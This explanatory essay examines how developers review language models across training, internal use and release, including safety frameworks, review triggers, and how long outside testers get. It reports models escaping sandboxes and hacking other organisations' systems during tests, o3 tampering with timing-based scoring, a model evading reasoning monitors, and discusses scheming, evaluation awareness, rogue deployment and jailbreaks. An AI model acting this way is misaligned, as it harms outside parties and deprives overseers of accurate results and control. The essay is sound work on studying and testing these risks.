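# Reviewing language models before and after release, and keeping pace with release cycles

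## What a release review is and why speed strains it

A release review is the testing, judgement and approval a developer uses to decide whether, how and to whom to release a language model, and later whether to keep it available. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text. They can answer questions, write, and now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Leading developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind release new models every few weeks or months, and a popular one can reach millions of people within days.

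The company that wants to release a model usually does most of the review itself. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026), the public account of how it tested them. Outside organisations, known as external evaluators, ran others, and Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to launch a model.

### From training to retirement

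In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and whatever scores well becomes more likely. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Anthropic calls them snapshots, a word that elsewhere means one fixed version of a model already in service. The developer's own teams can test each checkpoint, and Anthropic bases its final judgement of risk on both the release candidate and the trend across earlier checkpoints. It also tests a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model could answer a dangerous question.

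Developers sometimes have to pause training itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier (a program that flags suspect behaviour) to monitor that training. Outsiders have seldom seen this stage of development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, following models through training, evaluation and internal use.

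Next comes internal deployment, when the developer's staff and their automated agents start to use the model, often well before the public hears of it. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, and published the card six weeks later. Some models stay internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff heavily use a model known only as "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it.

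A review that waits for the finished model misses this period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during it, such as a model starting an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. After the incident, OpenAI put strict controls on its training and testing. Before its staff could widely use GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent, the model had to pass a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to what people intend, and then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also credits this internal use with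 shaping the safeguards at launch.

In a limited release, the developer gives only a chosen group access to the model. Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted people and organisations, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, is open to everyone. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities before releasing them more widely. External evaluators commonly test a model shortly before general release, and so do government testers that have an agreement with the developer. They can find things the developer's staff did not. For example, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

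General release opens the model to anyone with an account, so more people probe it than any test team could include. Businesses that build on the model can check how it handles their own documents, customers and software, which nobody else can do. The developer can watch real use. But the model also changes after release. OpenAI warns that the scores it prints for its older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and may differ from the scores it published at the time. New products also change what there is to test. On 29 September, less than four weeks after launch, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

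Retirement, when the developer stops serving a model, also creates work. A business that relied on the model has to switch to a replacement and retest its product, usually on the developer's timetable.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Every review combines questions about what evaluators call capability and propensity, which need different evidence. Capability is the worst a model can do when a determined person uses it or its safeguards are gone. Propensity is what the model will do in ordinary use, across millions of conversations with people who mean no harm.

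To assess the worst case, testers push the model as hard as they can. Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence use a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to plan catastrophic scenarios, then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. In a separate exercise, pairs of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Neither result measures how often an ordinary user will get a harmful answer.

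Hard tests can mislead readers on that point. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also ran a simulation closer to ordinary use, based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

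The two answers can also conflict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and less likely to break security and safety restrictions. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to. Somebody who wants a coding assistant will care mostly about the improved alignment, but a single verdict of "safer" would hide the findings that should worry somebody deciding how far to rely on monitoring.

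A developer can't settle either question by looking at how it trained the model. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs score well, and no one can yet read those numbers and say reliably what the model will do. Training can also produce skills that nobody set out to teach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get bigger. And the grader rewards what it can score, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on.

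Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the same view to scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo showed in 2024 that leading models were capable of scheming in controlled settings. To argue that a given model will not subvert its developer, Apollo wants support for four claims: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests found no tendency to it, the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and monitors would have caught the reasoning behind it. Clean test results support only the second claim, and they are weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

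Astra's clean score on one test is limited evidence of its reliability. OpenAI built the test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, to measure whether a model with a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. That is a large improvement on a known fault, but six days after launch OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

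### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers report a model's tests and safeguards in a system card, usually on release day. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, conduct as an agent, alignment, model welfare, and general ability. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess all its models together on a separate schedule.

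A system card is the developer's account of its own product, and it normally appears after the decision to release. The first version can contain errors. Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, because it had credited the quotation to the wrong model. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after launch, because it had misconfigured the test. Neither correction looks large enough to have changed a launch decision, but anyone who relies on a figure from a card should check the change log first.

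The card reports what a developer found, while a safety framework sets out beforehand which severe risks the developer will test for and what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Most of the policies name thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Most also specify when testing should happen, typically during training, before deployment and after it.

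Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. It met that threshold because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore needed safeguards for its own staff's use of Astra as well as the public's.

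It is less clear how much a framework binds the company that wrote it. All twelve companies in METR's survey provided for changing their policies, while nine stated conditions under which they would halt a deployment. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on thresholds that the company had updated since its previous report. Revising a threshold can be sensible when the science changes, but a reviewer then has to check which version of the framework applied at the time.

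### Why speed is a problem of its own

A fast release schedule causes problems even for a careful review. More computers speed up automated tests, but they help much less with recruiting biologists, reading long records of what a model did, or fixing a fault and testing the fix. Outside testers in particular have less time than they used to.

Each finding applies only to the version tested. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. System cards followed for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, which makes four in twelve weeks. No developer can repeat every slow test at that rate, and Anthropic says it may omit some of the most laborious ones for models that do not push the frontier. Instead, it compares the new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 notes that the company had assessed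 Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties.

This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the earlier assessment. Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk, the baseline for the card's comparison, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

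The model version can change even within a single review. Participants in the human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier checkpoint, partly because the later one refused too many of the questions. Anthropic calls the earlier checkpoint representative, which may well be true, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Documents and tests also go out of date. The August risk report described the company's models as of 15 July, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic admitted it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected gains in ability. A developer in that position needs time to build new tests before it can run them.

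A developer can also change a hosted model's behaviour for every user on the same day by updating what runs on its servers, as happened in 2025 when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter its users. A fault that would have reached a few thousand people in a slower rollout can reach every user before anyone has understood it.

### The case for not waiting

Delaying a release has drawbacks, including for people who would have benefited from the model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 produced strong candidates for drug design on nine of 14 protein targets. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics before release. Developers naturally pick their best examples for launch announcements, but these examples are real. A model that can find security flaws is also useful to the people who have to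 fix them.

A company that delays a release may also fall behind rivals that don't. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely pull ahead if it were the only one not to pause. This argument has some force, but people who make it tend to overstate it. OpenAI did slow down, and it released Astra on 3 September. The heavy use of Model 2 inside Anthropic also suggests that a company can hold back a release and still benefit from the model. Competition is a weaker argument against waiting if all the companies wait, and in September the leaders of several called for pacing development together.

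The best argument against long reviews, to my mind an underrated one, is that some faults show up only in real use.

Fable 5 went through its full review, but a weakness to a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards) came to light after launch and prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Another month of internal testing might or might not have found the weakness.

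That argument works well for faults a developer can reverse, but badly for a model that helps someone build a weapon or causes serious damage before its release. Those risks make a much stronger case for taking longer. Even then, the extra time has to go into useful tests. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

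A reviewer first decides which changes to a model call for a review, then secures enough time to test. The next steps are to forecast how the model will behave in ordinary use and to decide whether to launch it. If the model launches, the developer can release it in stages, monitor it, and withdraw or re-test it when something goes wrong. Government access before release and the legal duties to document and report run in parallel with these steps and have their own deadlines. After a few rounds, there is enough of a record to judge whether the reviews are keeping pace with the models, and what to change if they are not.

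## Deciding when a review is due

A model changes almost daily while a developer is building it, and nobody can run a full set of tests after each change. So developers decide in advance what will trigger a review. The trigger can be a public release, a jump in the model's ability or in the computing power behind it, a set date, or the start of internal deployment.

Release is the simplest trigger for a review. Outsiders can see the date, and by then the model is close to its final form, so testers can examine roughly what users will get. Reviewers also have some leverage because the company wants to release the model. But a rule based on release treats a minor update like a major advance, and it doesn't cover models that a company keeps for itself, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

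A trigger based on ability or training compute directs effort to the models most likely to be newly dangerous, and it can start a review halfway through training. It is hard to measure how much a model has improved, though. Compute is easy to count, but a model can improve considerably without more of it, through better post-training or tools. Measuring ability, which is what matters, requires the developer to run tests before it knows whether a review is due.

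Reviewing at fixed intervals avoids that circularity and also catches problems that aren't specific to one model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the company's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic Risk Report: 11 months without bio classifiers* (2026). A launch review of a single model would probably have missed that. The drawback is that developers don't release models on a schedule, and a dangerous one may appear the week after a report.

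A rule tied to internal deployment would cover models that never reach the public. But internal deployment is the hardest event to identify. One researcher may try a checkpoint months before thousands of agents use it to write the company's code, and outsiders can't see either event.

### Anthropic's triggers before 2026

Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has gone through nine versions since September 2023. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists changes to the triggers for a full assessment. At first, an assessment was due after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or after three months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more hardware, so doubling the computing power and using it twice as efficiently is a fourfold increase.

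The first version also called for a buffer, so that a model should pass its tests only if a successor with six times the effective compute would still fall short of the danger level. Because the next assessment was due at four times the effective compute, the company would in principle test again before any model became dangerous.

In October 2024, however, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict a buffer of this kind with its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish such a buffer. It had also finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

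Version 2.0, published that month, dropped the sixfold figure and doubled the interval to six months. The explanation is plausible, though doubling a deadline after missing it by three days looks bad. The three-month cycle had pushed staff to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods, and they had used the extra days to draw out more of the model's ability. A rushed test can also do harm if people rely on the result.

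### Risk reports since February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, a rewrite that introduced risk reports, took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

Under that version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whatever it releases in between. Each report describes the company's models and conduct as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every model available to the public on that date, but an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.

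Releasing a model between reports does not make the next report due sooner. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis only if it judges the new model "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed publicly. A cheaper, faster version of an existing model would therefore need only its system card.

If Anthropic determines that an unreleased model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may have started using the model well before the analysis is published. The rule for unreleased models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which require an extra analysis only on public release. The gap is odd because, according to the policy, internal tools can have fewer restrictions than public products.

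Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or looks set to, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration is likely.

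Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, can also request a review. In a full external review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. According to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. Anyone relying on the review clause would need to check whether it now applies.

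### Why Anthropic changed the policy

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that fixed thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

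Competition was the other main reason. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company now argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. It has moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and promises more public reporting on its own conduct.

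The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could bring costly safeguards or a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, discusses that incentive and largely accepts the company's case. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. They became more positive on a closer look because the old promise had an escape clause, they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the risk reports cover some internal models and explain why the company went ahead. They wrote that no other frontier developer did that in a structured way. They still worry that Anthropic judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

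That worry applies to the triggers too, because Anthropic alone decides whether a new model is "significantly more capable" and so whether its release needs any further analysis. The consequences of a review have also become weaker. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to add safeguards before going further. The company has kept its existing protections, but at higher levels of ability its firm commitments are mostly to publish its reasoning and pursue goals it can revise.

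### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties review to deployments. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. It also covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, resembled Anthropic's early policy. DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version calls for a review before external launch once a model reaches a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal deployments.

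Both companies had therefore taken steps towards reviewing internal use, though mainly for frontier models. Neither version set a fixed date for assessing all the company's models together.

### How far periodic review lags

Regular reports take time to write, and outside reviewers then need time to read them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered Anthropic's August risk report on 14 August. That was 30 days after the report's coverage date, the last day the policy allowed for publication. By the time METR finished reviewing the report, Anthropic had released several newer models.

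| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the coverage date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date of the risk report | 0 |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 | 9 |
| 14 August | Press covers the published report | 30 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the misalignment section | 97 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the automated-research section | 113 |

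The October review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

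The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

Their reason for agreeing matters for the timing, because a safety argument that rests on limited ability lasts only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic had released new models seven weeks before the review appeared. These September models may have been safe, and Anthropic had tested them separately and published a system card. But nobody can apply the July verdict to them without first checking whether the same limits still hold.

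A stricter deadline would have helped only a little. If METR had received the report on 14 August and taken 30 days, it would have published in mid-September, still after the release of Fable 5.1.

The February report followed a similar course. Anthropic released it alongside the new policy on 24 February, the same day that staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. METR (2026) published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 8 May, a month after the system card for Mythos Preview came out. The section on automated research argued that the risk was very low for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

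METR can work faster when a developer gives it direct access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, within weeks of the period it describes. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which limited what the public could learn from the report.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Coming 16 weeks later, this finding was of limited use to the public as an early warning.

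Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly start to improve themselves much faster. If Cotra is right, the safety of reporting every three to six months depends on the rule for updates between reports, and Anthropic decides when that rule applies.

### The case against waiting for release

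Even so, METR prefers periodic assessment of a whole company to assessment of one model at launch, at least for misalignment. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments much more promising than the usual practice of waiting for public deployment. METR tried the approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

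METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had argued in January 2025 that tests just before release come too late to prevent some harms. Testing just before sale makes sense for a car or a toy, because the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or an agent can pursue goals that nobody gave it. Theft is especially hard to deal with, because the company has to keep guarding a trained model even after it stops using it. At a minimum, METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

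For example, in July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intruder in part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

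Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that month that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He added that a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal testing. His comments appear in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

The breach is good evidence that outsiders can be harmed before a release review would normally finish. It is a weaker argument for just testing earlier, because the harm happened during a test. A developer that runs its most dangerous tests earlier without first securing the test environment may only cause harm sooner.

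Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic identified it only in August, after searching test records that its first scan had missed, so its February assessments of Opus 4.6 could not have taken the case into account.

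These incidents suggest another trigger, which should come before the others. Whenever a developer is about to run high-risk tests on a new model, a small review should check only what the model could reach from the test environment if it tried. This review would not make the tests safe on its own. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

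Developers have started to review models before internal use, as OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section on how the company reviews models before deploying them internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for legislation to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

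Critics want firmer promises in the meantime. Nathan Calvin objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defends both the framework and the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is hard to avoid until internal deployment has a settled definition, but a company could still promise to finish certain tests before, for example, letting its agents use a new model without a person approving each step.

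### What release-day review still adds

In the same January 2025 article, METR still calls testing before release probably necessary, because release is when strangers can first use a model for cybercrime or to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction. A company's staff are a small group that it can monitor and hold to account. The public includes people who will spend weeks looking for a way past the safeguards, and others who will follow bad medical advice without questioning it.

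Some parts of a product also don't exist until close to launch. The public version's filters may differ from the internal version's, so testing the internal version doesn't establish how well the public one will resist misuse. If a developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its outputs, the last chance to stop is just before release, because nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

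Release day also has the advantage of being public. If a model goes on sale without a system card, journalists and customers can notice the same day. They usually learn about internal deployment only if the company discloses it, so a promise to review models at that stage is much harder to check.

A developer that assesses a model before internal use can spend the days before release reviewing the public safeguards and anything that has changed since. Otherwise, it must fit the whole review into those days, and some outside testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks.

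## Allowing enough time for testing

How much a tester can learn in a few days depends on the test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives rough durations. A comparison on automated benchmarks takes a few days. A closer study of a worrying ability takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results need following up. Experiments with human participants need so many people and so much money that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model.

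Testers spend much of the time in the slower tests on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through better prompts, better tools or extra training. Without it, a model may fail because a tool broke or a question was badly worded, and the tester will record the model as less dangerous than it is.

### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking. One benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio has 350 questions about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. GPT-4.5 scored 56% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, while the average human score was 40%.

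Reviewers mostly use such scores to compare a new model with one the developer has already judged safe. According to the Forum, this comparison is often enough for minor improvements.

Benchmarks are fast because computers can run the attempts in parallel. OpenAI had GPT-4.5 try more than 100 hacking challenges 16 times each, and no one had to watch the more than 1,600 attempts.

A tester in a hurry will skip repeat runs and checks on what a score means. GPT-4.5 scored zero on every stage of a test about planning a biological attack because it refused to answer, while the version without safeguards scored 59% on one stage. Web browsing can inflate a score. OpenAI warned that its o3 model might look up test answers it was meant to work out.

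Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios in July 2026 that there was "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to give dangerous help or ignore its safeguards. They choose each question based on the last answer, so they can find problems that no benchmark covers. For GPT-4o, OpenAI asked its red teamers to explore what the model could do, look for new kinds of risk, and attack the safeguards while the company was still improving them. In the last phase, 65 people tested final release candidates.

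Outside testers who have one to three weeks with a model can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat one that failed (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

A short testing period mainly cuts out follow-up work. A biologist who gets a surprisingly good answer on Thursday has to check it against the literature, see whether the model can repeat it, and try related problems. If access ends on Friday, the biologist can only report the answer as an anecdote.

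Finding qualified evaluators also takes time. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI models, gives a doctorate or three years' relevant work as examples of suitable qualifications. It also suggests that developers seek outside evaluators through a public call open for 20 business days, which could easily last longer than the test.

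### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model does a long job on a computer, using software (a "scaffold") that gives it tools and feeds back the results. OpenAI allowed 24 hours for GPT-4.5 to attempt each of 75 data-science competitions, and up to 100 hours in some experiments. Testers with more computers can run all 75 at once, but they can't shorten a single attempt. A 100-hour run takes more than four days, so a tester with a week has no time for a second run after the first.

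A second test run is often more informative than the first, because the tester has seen what went wrong. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days and ran what OpenAI called "quick experiments", using a scaffold that METR had tuned for an older model, o1. The results were consistent with OpenAI's own benchmark scores, so they may well have been about right. But a scaffold built for GPT-4.5 might have improved its performance, and OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound for the same reason.

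METR's work on o3 went wrong in a different way, because the model cheated. One task was to make a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. In five of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring, for instance by making the timing functions record an implausibly short time. METR noticed and scored successful cheating as zero. A tester without time to read the records of those attempts might have reported them as impressive improvements to the code.

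A hurried agent test can make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is. METR tested o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and found no sign that it exceeded the best public models, but could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. That December, the American and British government testers, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), also described their joint findings on o1 as preliminary and a partial assessment.

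### Trials with human participants

The slowest tests measure what people achieve with a model's help. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources, then compare the results. A model may answer hard questions correctly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

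Four people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). These successes were too few for firm conclusions. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The models did seem to help a little. Of the people who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those who didn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More people with models than without also reached almost every intermediate step. The team later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. Its best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, meaning success was less likely with a model, to 2.6 times.

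The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and the team gave it to participants who had already spent six weeks with older models. They received Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the latter 13 days before the paper.

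Nobody could have used this trial to decide whether to release any of the models in it, but it is useful as evidence that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to what novices accomplish in a laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

A shorter trial would have been worse, because eight weeks were already too few for most people to finish. The team suggests that future studies may need to run longer or start with a larger pilot. The result also doesn't describe the worst case, because participants had only four hours of training in using language models, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and nobody had built special tools around the models for them.

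The Forum suggests running such studies periodically and applying the results to later models. That seems to be the only practical approach, but someone then has to judge whether the old results apply to the new model, and will probably use benchmarks to do so. If the new model scores about the same as the old ones, it probably gives novices about the same help. The old trial is a poor guide to a model that scores much higher, although reviewers most need guidance on such models.

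### How long outside testers have had

Developers often don't disclose how long outside testers had a model. miclchen collected the durations that developers and testers have published in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results. OpenAI's system cards confirm the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3. The other rows below rely on miclchen's quotations from system cards and test reports. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

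| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Not stated | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | From first access to the end of testing | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
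| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Work on earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days | From first checkpoint to release; testing took 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | From access to an early snapshot until launch | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Evaluation | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing | miclchen |
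| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing | miclchen |
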